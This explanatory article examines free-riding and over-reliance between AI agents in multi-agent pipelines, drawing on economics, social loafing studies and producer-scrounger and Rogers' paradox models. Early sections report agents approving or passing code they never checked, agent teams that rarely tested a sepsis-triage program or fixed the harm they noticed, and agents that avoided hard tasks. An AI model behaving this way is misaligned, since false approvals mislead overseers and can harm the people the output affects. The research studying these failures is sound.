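# Free-riding and over-reliance on other agents' outputs in multi-agent AI systems

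## What counts as free-riding or over-reliance between AI agents?

In economics, free-riding means benefiting from other people's effort while contributing too little of one's own. Similarly, in multi-agent AI systems, where several AI agents work on a task together or side by side, one agent can use another's result instead of producing or checking its own. This saves computation and is often what the designer wanted. But it can also leave the group with too little independent work to catch a mistake before it passes through every stage.

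An agent here is an AI model, usually a large language model, that takes actions or produces results over several steps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent as a language model plus tools, memory, and code that carries out the model's actions and feeds the results back. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and repeats. A pipeline is an arrangement in which one agent's output becomes another agent's input.

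In a small software pipeline, a planner breaks a request into parts, a coder writes the program, a reviewer is meant to read the code, and a tester is meant to run it. Suppose the reviewer approves the code after a glance because the tester will run it anyway, and the tester passes it without running it because the reviewer approved it. The program then ships with two approvals even though no agent has properly checked it.

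In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this. They asked a single coding agent and a team of one project manager and eight coders to each build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a limit on cost, and no program could meet both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's program did. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. The Mythos teams ran the assembled program on real data less often than the lone agent did, noticed the harm less often, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they noticed it. Across the models, differences in these three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap. Adding reviewers who had to approve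 each coder's work did not reliably help. The same behaviours appeared on a second task, building a news recommender, but explained the gap less well. All the models tested came from Anthropic.

### Tokens and arrangements

Skipping a step saves money because developers generally pay for each token, a word or piece of a word, that a language model reads or writes. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many as a chat.

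Checking can take up a large share of the tokens a multi-agent system uses. In *Tokenomics*, Salim, Latendresse and colleagues (2026) traced 30 small projects through ChatDev, a framework in which agents design, write, review and test software in sequence. The agents ran on GPT-5. Code review took 59.4% of the tokens on average, while writing the first version took 8.6%. ChatDev's agents decide for themselves which phases to run, and they ran the testing phase in only 12 of the 30 projects. The other 18 may not have needed testing, but the four-agent example depends on the same kind of decision about whether to run a check.

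Review costs so much partly because a reviewer has to read. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that rereading already processed text at each step is the largest item in a coding agent's bill, even though a token of new output costs roughly 80 times as much as a reread token.

Most multi-agent systems resemble one of four arrangements, or a mixture of them:

- **A chain of stages.** Each agent works on what the previous one hands over, as in the four-agent example. The temptation is to trust whatever arrives.
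- **A lead agent with helpers.** The lead divides the task, hands out the pieces and combines the results. Anthropic's research system works this way. The helpers see only their own piece, and the lead often sees only their summaries.
- **Peers in debate.** Each agent answers, reads the others' answers and revises, usually over several rounds. An agent can simply adopt what the others wrote.
- **A shared store of results.** Agents read from and write to a common file, memory or website, and an agent can read without ever adding anything.

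Shared stores of information can arise without anyone planning them. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, thousands of agents found that a small public wiki would accept their edits and used it to help one another pass a timed test. Behavioural ecologists who study animals that feed in groups use "producers" for the animals that search for food and "scroungers" for those that wait to use what a producer finds.

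In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how much extra work coordination creates compared with using a single agent. Agents that worked separately and only pooled their outputs at the end added 58%. Debate among peers added 263%, a lead agent with helpers 285%, and a lead agent whose helpers also talked to each other 515%. Because reading each other's work adds so much, a designer has good reason to leave some of that reading out, but it is hard to know which parts.

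### Reuse, free-riding and over-reliance

Reuse means taking another agent's output as it is, or as a starting point, whether or not this is wise. Reuse is not a fault in itself, since there would be little point in having a planner if the coder had to write its own plan before reading the planner's.

Free-riding means benefiting from others' effort while contributing less than the group's result needs. Reusing another agent's output becomes free-riding when the group needed independent work and did not get it. For example, a reviewer that approves code at a glance misses bugs that an independent review can catch. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes a review agent at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. The reviewer starts with none of the coder's context. Even in code that Devin wrote, it finds an average of two bugs per set of proposed changes, and about 58% of them are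 severe.

Over-reliance means accepting another agent's output when the expected loss from its errors outweighs the resources needed to check or redo it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) uses a more general version of this standard, calling reliance calibrated when the agent picks the action with the lowest expected total loss, counting both the resources the action uses and its effect on everything that follows. A check is therefore worth only the loss it would prevent, which is nothing if no possible result could change what the agent does next.

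An example with invented numbers shows how the definitions differ. Suppose the coder's program has a serious defect one time in twenty, and shipping a defect loses 200 units of value. Without checks, the expected loss is 10 units. A proper review or a proper test each uses resources worth 4 units. Each catches nine defects in ten, and their misses are independent.

| Who really checks | Cost of checking | Expected loss from defects | Total |
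| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The reviewer or the tester | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Both | 8 | 0.1 | 8.1 |

The group needs exactly one check. If the tester checks the code, the reviewer is right to approve it without reviewing it, since a review would use 4 units and save 0.9. That is a sensible division of labour. If the tester also skips its check, the same decision by the reviewer is free-riding, because nobody has checked the code. Whether an agent is free-riding therefore depends on what the rest of the group does and can't be determined by observing that agent alone.

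Over-reliance depends instead on what evidence the agent had when it accepted the output. The reviewer had some excuse, since running the code was the tester's job. The tester had less excuse, because no agent came after it and it had only an approval without comments, which is weak evidence that anyone had read the code. By accepting that approval, the tester left an expected loss of 10, when a check costing 4 would have reduced it by 9. The tester therefore both free-rides and over-relies, while the reviewer arguably only free-rides.

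The example comes from software engineering, where checking ought to be easiest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls software engineering the exception among agent tasks because a program can verify the output and errors surface quickly. A pipeline that writes market analysis has no equivalent of running the code to check its output.

### Three causes that look alike from outside

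An agent might approve another agent's work without reading it because the reward makes checking not worth the effort, because training left it with that habit, or because it misjudges how reliable the other agent is. These causes need different remedies, even though they produce the same behaviour.

The reward problem is the one economists have studied most. In *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, Yu and Pant (2026) start from economist Bengt Holmström's result that self-interested team members all shirk when the team shares its output equally and each member bears the full cost of its own effort. They apply it to superficial code reviews by people and to AI agents whose cost of effort is computation. In a team of *n*, an agent whose effort adds value *v* to the group gets back only *v/n*. If the effort costs *c*, the agent skips it whenever *v/n* is less than *c*, even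 if the group would gain because *v* is greater than *c*. In the example, a check costs 4 and is worth 9 to the group, but the agent that checks gets only a quarter of that benefit, or 2.25. An agent rewarded on this basis therefore does not check, even if it accurately predicts what the others will do.

Agents can also fail to contribute out of habit, without any wish to profit at their partners' expense. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that training teaches agents to follow specifications closely, and that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that acts outside its scope can do harm. In a team, however, this habit means that no agent handles work that falls between assignments. Yan describes another case from Cognition, in which sub-agents do not by default pass on messages meant for other agents, because their training never required it. Models also differ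 in how much they share. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could save an intermediate result to a store where a partner could use it, though the instructions described the store as being for the agent's own convenience. Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved a result in 100 trials, Claude Sonnet 5 did in 9 of 50, and Claude Haiku 4.5 always did.

A badly set reward or a trained habit can lead an agent to leave work undone without any intention to cheat. If doing less scored well in training, the agent can learn to do less without representing this as taking advantage of anyone.

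An agent that relies on a peer through mistaken judgment would check the peer's work if it had the odds right. The tester acts as though a reviewer's approval removes nine defects in ten, when this reviewer's approval removes none. Reid and colleagues list poor assessment of peers among the structural risks of multi-agent systems because it leads agents to accept flawed information uncritically. Better information should help an agent that has misjudged a peer, though perhaps not completely, but it would not help an agent whose reward is lower when it checks. When Chu and Huang gave models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence about a partner, some errors disappeared and new ones appeared, so a model can evidently have the right estimate of a peer and still choose the wrong action.

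It is hard to distinguish these causes using outputs alone. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Wilson Lin of the coding-tool company Cursor, describes running large numbers of coding agents that had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. Lin reports that the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and that none took responsibility for the hard problems. A trained habit of caution could explain this, but so could a mistaken expectation that other agents would take the hard parts. Separating planners from workers solved most of the coordination problems, but that does not show which cause was responsible.

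Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, give some evidence of whether an agent did the work itself. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) showed models wrong answers from simulated peers, then compared the models' reasoning with their final answers. In one condition with two peers, the reasoning was valid 68% of the time, but the final answer was correct only 23% of the time. Those models had often done the work and then dropped it for the group's answer. An agent that never did the reasoning would have given the same wrong answer. One of the three models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed neither failure.

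Such traces are often not public. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research. Code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. Gaps in verification are also one of the three groups in Cemri and colleagues' (2025) taxonomy of multi-agent failures.

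### A correct copy and a needless repeat

Over-reliance is defined by the expected loss at the moment an agent accepts another's output, whether or not that output proves correct. The coder's program in the example is sound nineteen times in twenty, so the tester's copied pass is usually correct, but the tester is still over-relying each time it copies one. An agent that accepts a highly reliable source on a trivial matter has not over-relied, even when the source turns out to be wrong.

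Whether a correct copy is free-riding depends on what the group needed from the copier. If a person reads the tester's copied pass as a second confirmation, that person has only one opinion where there appear to be two. Copying can also narrow a group's search. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026), groups of ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown payoffs, and each agent could look at what a peer had just chosen. With the model GPT-OSS-20B, a copied option was better than the best one the copier had found alone in 93.2% of comparable cases. These copies look like good individual decisions, but the groups tried far fewer distinct options than groups whose members could not look. The copying counts as free-riding only to the extent that the group needed the options nobody tried.

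An agent that needlessly redoes work makes the opposite error, which is neither free-riding nor over-reliance by the definitions above. Chu and Huang built 32 scenarios in which the best choice was to skip testing a partner's work, but six of their seven models regularly tested it anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32. Across all models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have reduced later costs at all. In another case, a test cost 0.30 and saved an expected 0.046.

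Unnecessary work can occur alongside free-riding or over-reliance. Anthropic found that when its lead agent gave vague instructions, helpers duplicated each other's searches and left gaps. A tester that rewrites the plan and reformats the code but never runs the program uses many tokens without providing the group's only check. How much work an agent does is therefore a poor measure of whether it is free-riding.

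Free-riding also differs from more hostile behaviour such as collusion, sabotage and withholding help. Collusion requires agents to coordinate for their own gain against the interests of the people they serve, and the reviewer and the tester did not coordinate. Sabotage is action that makes the result worse, whereas a free-rider leaves needed work undone. An agent that withholds help keeps back something the others need, but a free-rider has not done the work that would give it anything to share.

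## Why do some members of a group search while others wait to copy?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest will often fail to act on it. If a union wins a higher wage, every worker in the trade gets the raise, including those who never paid dues. A self-interested worker therefore leaves the effort to others, much like the reviewer that approves code at a glance. Olson made exceptions for small groups and for cases where something forces or rewards a contribution. According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, this argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

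The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats free-riding as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each member does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, yet everyone would be better off if all contributed. Real people are less selfish than this. In laboratory versions of the game, each player divides a sum between a private account and a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and splits equally. Players typically contribute around half at first and less in later rounds.

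### Why sharing an output weakens the incentive to work

Olson wrote about benefits that reach everyone, but Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, found a similar problem in teams whose members can divide their output however they like. If nobody can observe individual effort and the members split the whole output among themselves, no rule for splitting it, including the equal shares Yu and Pant assumed, will lead self-interested members to work as hard as would be best for the team.

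Border (2004), in the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams*, explains why a rule that always pays out exactly what the team earns can't keep everyone working at the level that is best for the team. Suppose everyone is working at that level, and then one member slacks off a little, so that output falls by one dollar. Nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to cut every member's pay by enough to deter slacking. At the best level of effort, producing the last dollar of output takes a member about a dollar's worth of effort, so each member's pay has to fall by about a dollar. In a team of ten, total pay would have to fall by about ten dollars, but the rule can cut it by only one, because output fell by only one dollar.

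The problem goes away if the team doesn't always pay out everything it earns. Suppose each of four agents can do work that costs it 4 and adds 9 to the group's output, the same terms as the code check described earlier. If all four work, the output is 36. An outside owner promises each agent 5 if the output reaches 36 and nothing otherwise. An agent that slacks saves 4 but loses 5, so it works, and the owner keeps the remaining 16. Holmström took this as a reason for firms to have owners who are partly separate from the workers.

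The scheme is fragile, though, because an agent that expects a teammate to slack has no reason to work when the target is already out of reach. All four agents slacking is therefore also an equilibrium. Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that such schemes don't generally produce the best effort when members dislike risk.

A reward in AI training is only a number, so unlike a partner's share, it doesn't have to come out of the team's earnings. The designer can therefore credit every agent with the full 9 that a check is worth. An agent that would be the only one to check then gains 5 by checking. This removes Holmström's obstacle, but a shared reward still doesn't indicate which agent's work earned it.

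### Social loafing

People also slack off when there is no money to divide. The French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann had people pull on a rope alone and in groups. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports that one person pulled with an average force of 63 kg, three people together pulled 160 kg, and eight pulled 248 kg, which is 49% of eight times the individual average. Researchers have since named a scaling law for teams of AI agents after Ringelmann.

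Some of this loss could come from people pulling at slightly different moments or in different directions. To separate poor coordination from reduced effort, Ingham and colleagues (1974) had blindfolded participants pull alone while believing that others were pulling with them. Participants pulled at 90% of their solo strength when they thought they had one helper, and at 85% when they thought they had two to six.

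Latané and colleagues did something similar with shouting. Groups of six male students shouted as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of a crowd. When all six shouted together, they produced 36% of the sound that their solo efforts added up to. When a student shouted alone but believed that five others were shouting with him, he reached 74% of his solo level. So in groups of six, reduced effort accounts for about 26 points of the 64-point loss, and poor coordination for the rest. Taking pairs and sixes together, Latané and colleagues attributed about half the loss to each cause. They called the drop in individual effort social loafing.

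One of their explanations is the same 1/*n* incentive as in Yu and Pant's model, except that group members share approval instead of output. This would cut the incentive to a sixth in a group of six, but the students still shouted at about three-quarters strength. People evidently have other reasons to make an effort when asked.

Norbert Kerr and Steven Bruun (1983) tested another explanation, that people work less when they feel dispensable. Less able members made less effort when the group's score depended on its best member, and more able members made less effort when the score depended on the worst member. Code review resembles the best-member case because only the reviewer or the tester needs to catch a bug, so each can treat its own check as dispensable.

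Steven Karau and Kipling Williams (1993) combined 78 studies of social loafing and found that people working collectively put in less effort than people working alone, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Loafing was weaker when someone could evaluate each person's contribution, when the task mattered to the participants, and when they expected their co-workers to do badly. It was also weaker in East Asian samples than in Western ones.

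None of this quite explains why some members work while others wait, because in Olson's and Holmström's accounts all members of a group can face the same incentive and so all do too little. For a division between those who work and those who wait to last, members must benefit from waiting only while enough others work.

### The producer–scrounger game

The biologists Christopher Barnard and Richard Sibly described such a situation in 1981, using captive flocks of house sparrows. In their game, a bird can find food itself (produce) or feed on what others find (scrounge), but not both at once. Scroungers do well when they are rare, because they have many producers to follow and few rivals for the leftovers, but when they are common they crowd around a few finds and do worse than producers. The flock therefore tends towards a mixture in which both tactics do equally well.

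Vickery and colleagues (1991) calculated what the mixture of searchers and copiers in a group should be. *Consequences of multiple simultaneous opportunities to exploit others' efforts on free riding* (Dubois and Richard-Dionne, 2020) derives the same result as a special case of a broader model.

In a flock of *G* birds, a fraction *p* are producers and the rest are scroungers. One producer finds a patch containing *F* items of food and eats *a* of them before any other bird arrives. The ratio *a/F* is called the finder's share. The finder and all the scroungers then split the remaining *F − a* items equally, so 1 + (1 − *p*)*G* birds share them. The other producers are still searching and get nothing from this patch.

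A scrounger's payoff from each patch is therefore

(*F − a*) / (1 + (1 − *p*)*G*).

A producer gets that amount plus *a*, but only if it is the finder, which happens once in every *pG* patches on average. Its expected payoff is

(1/*pG*) × [*a* + (*F − a*) / (1 + (1 − *p*)*G*)].

Setting the two payoffs equal and multiplying through by *pG* and by the number of birds sharing gives

*a*(1 + *G − pG*) + (*F − a*) = *pG*(*F − a*).

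After cancelling the terms that appear on both sides, this leaves *aG + F = pGF*, or

***p* = *a/F* + 1/*G*.**

If a flock of ten birds feeds on patches of 20 items, and the finder of each patch gets 5 items before the others, the stable fraction of producers is 5/20 + 1/10 = 0.35. That is an average of 3.5 producers, which a real flock can reach if some birds alternate between roles. The table gives the payoffs per patch for different mixtures.

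| Producers | Scroungers | Items per producer | Items per scrounger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 3.5 | 6.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.39 | 7.5 |

When there are five producers, a bird does better by scrounging, so some producers switch, but when there are only two, it does better by producing. If the finder's advantage *a* falls from 5 items to 1, the stable fraction of producers drops to 1/20 + 1/10 = 0.15, or 1.5 birds. If *a* falls to zero, only the 1/*G* term remains, so a flock of any size ends up with one producer.

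A stable mixture can leave the flock with less food than if every bird searched. With 3.5 producers, each bird still averages two items per patch, the same as if all ten searched. But if every searching bird finds food at the same rate, the flock finds only 35% as many patches as it would with ten searchers, and so eats 35% as much. With the smaller finder's advantage, it eats 15% as much. William Vickery, in later work on food chains, likewise notes that a group with scroungers spends less time looking for food than a group without them.

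The formula assumes that the flock exploits one patch at a time. Dubois and Richard-Dionne allow an average of *k* patches to be available at once, and the producer fraction becomes *a/F* + *k/G*. If two patches are open on average, the example gives 0.45 instead of 0.35, because the scroungers spread out and take less from each finder. The number of open patches depends on how many birds are searching, so the full solution has to find both together. Their model also gives more producers when food lies in many poor patches than when it lies in a few rich ones, because the finder eats a larger fraction of a poor patch before scroungers arrive.

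The evidence from birds is mixed. *A test of the producer-scrounger foraging game in captive flocks* points out that the payoffs in Barnard and Sibly's own sparrows contradicted the game's predictions. Scroungers did no better than producers when scrounging was rare, and ate faster than producers when it was common. Spice finches fitted the game better, producing less and scrounging more when producing became harder.

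### Great tits at a puzzle box

*Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds* (Aplin and Morand-Ferron, 2017) reports the longest-running test in the wild, a three-winter study of great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford. In each of five areas, the researchers trained two males to slide open the door of a box of live mealworms, released the birds, and installed three such boxes. Other birds learned from these males how to open the door. Most of the birds carried electronic tags, so the perch could record their visits. The door stayed open for one second after a bird left. The researchers counted a bird as producing if it opened the door itself, and as scrounging if it slipped in during that second.

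The boxes recorded 176,107 rewarded visits by 586 birds. Scrounging made up 33% of the visits in the first experimental periods and about a quarter in later winters. Nearly every frequent visitor both produced and scrounged, but the birds fell into two distinct groups. In the first periods, one group scrounged on about 27% of its visits and the other on about 86%. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for roughly half of the variation in tactics, both within a season and from one year to the next, even though the birds didn't see the boxes for 9 to 12 months between seasons. Every returning producer was still a producer, but a little over half of the returning scroungers had become producers.

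Birds that arrived late at the boxes, or took longer to learn how to open them, scrounged more. Females, adults and birds that fed in larger flocks also scrounged more, and areas with more birds had a higher proportion of scroungers. A bird's score on a standard test of boldness in exploring made no detectable difference. Aplin and Morand-Ferron suggest that the roles reinforce themselves because a bird that comes late finds plenty of others to follow, gets less practice at opening the door, and so has more reason to keep following. Some scroungers switch to opening the door themselves when they eventually learn how.

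The link between group size and scrounging agrees with the formula, since 1/*G* shrinks as the flock grows. The study is weaker evidence for the idea that both tactics are equally beneficial. Birds that favoured producing tended to make more rewarded visits, and the researchers didn't measure how much effort each visit took.

Giraldeau, Hogan and Clinchy (1990) found no specialised producers or scroungers in flocks of two other bird species. *An asymmetric producer-scrounger game*, a study of coho salmon, describes an experiment in which Morand-Ferron and colleagues put the nutmeg mannikins (spice finches) that scrounged most into one flock. After about three days, that flock had the same mix of producing and scrounging as flocks made up of the birds that had scrounged least. Removing the scroungers from a flock of that species would therefore only have led some of the remaining birds to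 start scrounging.

### Food gets eaten, but files don't

Economists call a resource rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Food is rival, and the derivation above depends on dividing it up. A file isn't rival, so if one agent finds a working method and nine others copy it, the first agent still has the whole method.

The puzzle boxes were already some way towards this. Each held about 500 mealworms, and the researchers refilled it up to twice a day, so a scrounger that took a worm after the producer had left with its own cost the producer very little. (Scroungers could also push producers off the perch, which did cost them something.)

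Some of what AI agents share is rival, meaning that one agent's use leaves less for the others. A shared token budget runs out, and only one agent can win a prize for the first correct answer. The food game applies fairly directly to these cases. Copying a result does not use it up, so any harm has to come from discoveries that nobody makes because too few agents are searching, or from errors that spread with the copies.

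A group can miss discoveries when its members wait to copy each other instead of searching. Suppose ten agents need a method for some task. Each agent that searches loses 4 points and has an independent 30% chance of finding a method. A method is worth 20 points to every agent that has it, and copying is free. If nobody else is searching, an agent that searches gains 0.3 × 20 = 6 points on average, which is more than the 4 it loses. If one other agent is searching, the average gain falls to 4.2, because the other agent may find a method anyway, but this is still slightly more than 4. With two others searching, it falls to 2.94, so a third agent does better by waiting. Two agents therefore search and eight wait.

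The group would do best with eight searchers. Two searchers find a method 51% of the time, for a net gain to the group of 94, while eight find one 94% of the time, for a net gain of about 156. Each search benefits all ten agents, but an agent deciding whether to search counts only its own tenth of the benefit. This is Olson's problem, except that a few agents still find it worth searching.

If the first search were certain to succeed, the group would need only one searcher, and nine copiers would do no harm because more searching couldn't improve the result. In the food game, by contrast, every additional scrounger takes food from the birds already sharing it.

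In the example, the agent that finds the method benefits no more than the copiers do, so it has no finder's share. If every agent whose own search succeeded also received a private reward of 12, searching would be worthwhile for eight agents, which is the number the group needs.

An AI agent can have a finder's share without a special reward, but only if doing the work gives it something that copying doesn't. It might receive individual credit, or have the result before the others when a deadline is near. It may also have learned which approaches failed, which helps if the task changes slightly and the copied file no longer works. A team that posts every result immediately, with complete notes, and shares a single score gives its searchers almost none of these advantages. Agents can also copy a result faster than birds can fly to a patch, which leaves the searcher less time to benefit from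 it alone.

Copying makes agents more likely to be wrong at the same time. Suppose an agent's answer is wrong one time in twenty. The expected number of wrong answers among ten agents is 0.5, whether they all work separately or nine copy the tenth. But with copying, all ten are wrong together one time in twenty. If they work separately and their mistakes are independent, that practically never happens. And when all ten agree on a wrong answer, nothing in their answers reveals the error.

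Both kinds of harm assume that a copier adds nothing of its own, which evolutionary theorists call information parasitism. In a changing environment, this leads to Rogers' paradox, where copying spreads until the group does no better on average than it did before anyone copied. But in *Skill learning and the evolution of social learning mechanisms*, van der Post, Franz and Laland (2016) simulated foragers learning what to eat and how to process it, and found that learning from others nearly always produced new information as well. A forager that saw a neighbour eating something became more likely to try it, and learned from the attempt. Similarly, an agent that starts from a colleague's program, runs it and fixes what breaks isn't much of a scrounger, while one that passes the file on unopened adds nothing.

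Another difference is that mannikins switch tactics within days in response to payoffs, and the equilibrium in the formula applies only because they do. A deployed language model usually keeps the same weights from one task to the next, and hunger doesn't drive it to change tactics. Payoffs can shape its behaviour during training, or through a developer who replaces agents that do badly. Otherwise, nothing pushes a team towards 35% producers or any other stable fraction. Ten copies of one model with the same instructions might all search, or might all wait for someone else to start.

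## Why can cheap copying leave the whole group no better off?

Free copying can fail to leave a group better off on average, even though copying a file takes nothing from the agent that wrote it. The anthropologist Alan Rogers described such a case in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), using an imaginary species called the snerdwump that lives in a changing world. Some snerdwumps find out for themselves which behaviour currently works, which takes effort. Others copy a member of the previous generation, which takes less effort, but the behaviour they copy may be out of date. The way of learning that leaves more offspring becomes more common. Copying spreads, but the average snerdwump ends up no better off than if copying had never existed.

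Rogers argued against the view that a capacity for culture could evolve only if it made those who had it better adapted. The result became known as Rogers' paradox because people evidently gain a great deal by learning from each other.

### How the copiers' advantage disappears

The snerdwumps' world is in one of two states, and a different behaviour suits each. The right behaviour adds *b* to a snerdwump's baseline fitness *w*, and the wrong one subtracts *b*. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability *u*, after which either state is equally likely. Behaviour based on information from before a disturbance is therefore right half the time and adds nothing to fitness on average.

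A snerdwump that learns alone always finds the right behaviour, but the effort uses up a fraction *c* of the benefit *b*. Its fitness is *w* + *b*(1 − *c*), whatever the others do.

A copier imitates a random member of the previous generation, which may itself have copied someone in the generation before. Following this chain back eventually leads to a snerdwump that learned from the world directly. If a fraction *p* of the population copies, the chain goes back *t* generations with probability *p*^(*t* − 1) × (1 − *p*), and no disturbance has occurred since then with probability (1 − *u*)^*t*. Adding up all the possible lengths gives the fitness of a copier when copying is free:

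*w* + *b*(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

When copiers are rare, nearly every chain is one generation long. As copiers spread, the chains lengthen and the information at the end of them gets older. Rogers illustrated this with *w* = *b* = 1, *c* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.8, so learning alone is expensive and the world is very unstable. The formulas then give these values:

| Share of copiers | Fitness of a copier | Fitness of a lone learner | Population average |
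| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost none | 1.200 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 29% | 1.151 | 1.100 | 1.115 |
| 56% | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 80% | 1.048 | 1.100 | 1.058 |
| All | 1.000 | – | 1.000 |

The group does best on average when about 29% of its members copy. Copiers still do better than lone learners at that point, so copying spreads until it reaches 56% and the group's gain disappears. *Does Culture Evolve?*, a set of course notes that redraws Rogers' figure in code, shows the same rise and return to the baseline.

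The paradox predicts that copying brings the group no gain at equilibrium, but it doesn't predict a collapse. If more than 56% copy, lone learners do better than copiers and become more common again, which brings the average back up to 1.1. This correction depends on successful strategies spreading. If they don't spread, a team of AI agents made up entirely of copiers could remain in the bottom row of the table, where the information is no better than a guess.

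Even with selection, the average can fall below the baseline if strategies spread only between neighbours. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid, where each copier imitated one of its eight neighbours and offspring replaced a neighbour of their parent. Copiers next to a lone learner did best, so copiers kept spreading into the lone learners' territory. Copiers farther from the lone learners were imitating each other's outdated behaviour. Copying could take over almost the whole population and leave it worse off than lone learners would have been. When survival depended on fitness, some of these populations died out. When offspring could settle anywhere on the grid, Rogers' original result returned, even if copying remained local.

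### Paying for information that others can read for free

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a related problem in financial markets in 1980. Suppose some traders pay for research on a company, and their buying and selling moves its share price. Other traders can then infer the findings from the price. If the price revealed everything, the traders who paid would earn no more from trading than those who didn't, so they would be worse off by the cost of the research. Nobody would then pay for research, but once the price no longer reflected any, doing some would become profitable.

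Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices can't reflect all available information if it is costly to gather. Traders who pay for research can recover their costs only if other influences on the price hide enough of what they learned. At equilibrium, informed and uninformed traders do equally well, just as lone learners and copiers do in Rogers' model. Noise in the price gives informed traders a finder's share, as the delay in copying does for lone learners.

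*Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes economic models in which groups explore too little when everyone can see the results of one another's choices. The ten agents behaved similarly when they left the search for a method to two of them. Experiments with people give mixed results, although several found less exploration in groups.

### Adding an AI system that learns from everyone

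Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, asked whether the paradox would still hold if everyone could copy an AI system. They first simulated 1,000 people without an AI system. At each step, the best behaviour changes with probability 0.01. Someone who learns alone succeeds 66% of the time, but a 0.05 penalty for learning reduces this to 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.627. People with the right behaviour survive the step with probability 0.93, and the rest with probability 0.85. New people replace those who die, and inherit their way of learning from the survivors. If everyone learns alone, the proportion with the right behaviour settles at 0.627 × 0.93 = 0.583.

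Collins and colleagues then let people copy a random member of the population without penalty. A copier succeeds if that person had the right behaviour and the world hasn't changed since. Over 200,000 steps, the level again settled at about 0.58.

These numbers illustrate the paradox less clearly than Rogers' do. In a population at 0.583, a copier succeeds 0.99 × 0.583 = 57.7% of the time, compared with 62.7% for a lone learner, so under the published formulas copying shouldn't spread. Collins and colleagues report that both copiers and lone learners were present at equilibrium, so copiers in the simulation probably had some advantage that the formulas leave out.

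In the next simulation, the AI system learns from the entire population after every step, so its chance of giving the right answer becomes the proportion of people who have the right behaviour. Anyone can copy it without penalty. The population still settled at about 0.58, even when copying other people carried a higher penalty or was less reliable, which made the AI system relatively more attractive.

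The result depends on the rather pessimistic assumption that an AI system drawing on everyone's answers is right only as often as an average person. If 58% of 1,000 people have the right behaviour, a system that gave the most common answer would nearly always be right, except just after a change. It would still need enough people to keep checking the world, but it would be a much better source than the simulated system.

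Collins and colleagues also changed how the AI system learns. Updating it more often helped only up to a point, while updating it too rarely left the population worse off, especially when the world changed quickly. Letting the system learn directly from the world helped substantially when this took few resources and usually succeeded. This case most resembles an AI agent that runs its own code or experiments. But when the system's own learning took few resources and was often wrong, the population did worse unless people rejected its bad answers.

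In another simulation, each use of the AI system reduced a person's chance of learning successfully alone by a tenth, so seven uses would cut it by more than half. The population ended up knowing less than it would have without this effect, even though people could reject answers that didn't work. When people could also copy each other, which carried a larger penalty than using the AI but didn't reduce their skill, they gradually shifted to doing that, and the population's level of knowledge stayed high.

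### Checking whether the copy works

Rogers listed four simplifications in the model that might explain why human culture is more useful than snerdwump culture. In the model, successful individuals are no more likely than others to be copied, learners don't favour better behaviours, nobody improves what they have copied, and individuals don't choose between copying and learning alone according to how good the available information is. Most replies to the paradox drop one or more of these simplifications.

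*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) drops the assumption that individuals can't switch between copying and learning alone. Its critical learner copies first and tries alone only if the copied solution is unsatisfactory. This strategy always does better than pure copying and usually better than pure individual learning. Once it is common, other strategies can't displace it unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment varies a great deal, or copying takes much more effort than learning alone. Switching is plausible because most organisms that can learn alone can also learn from others, according to the textbook chapter *Rogers paradox a solution*.

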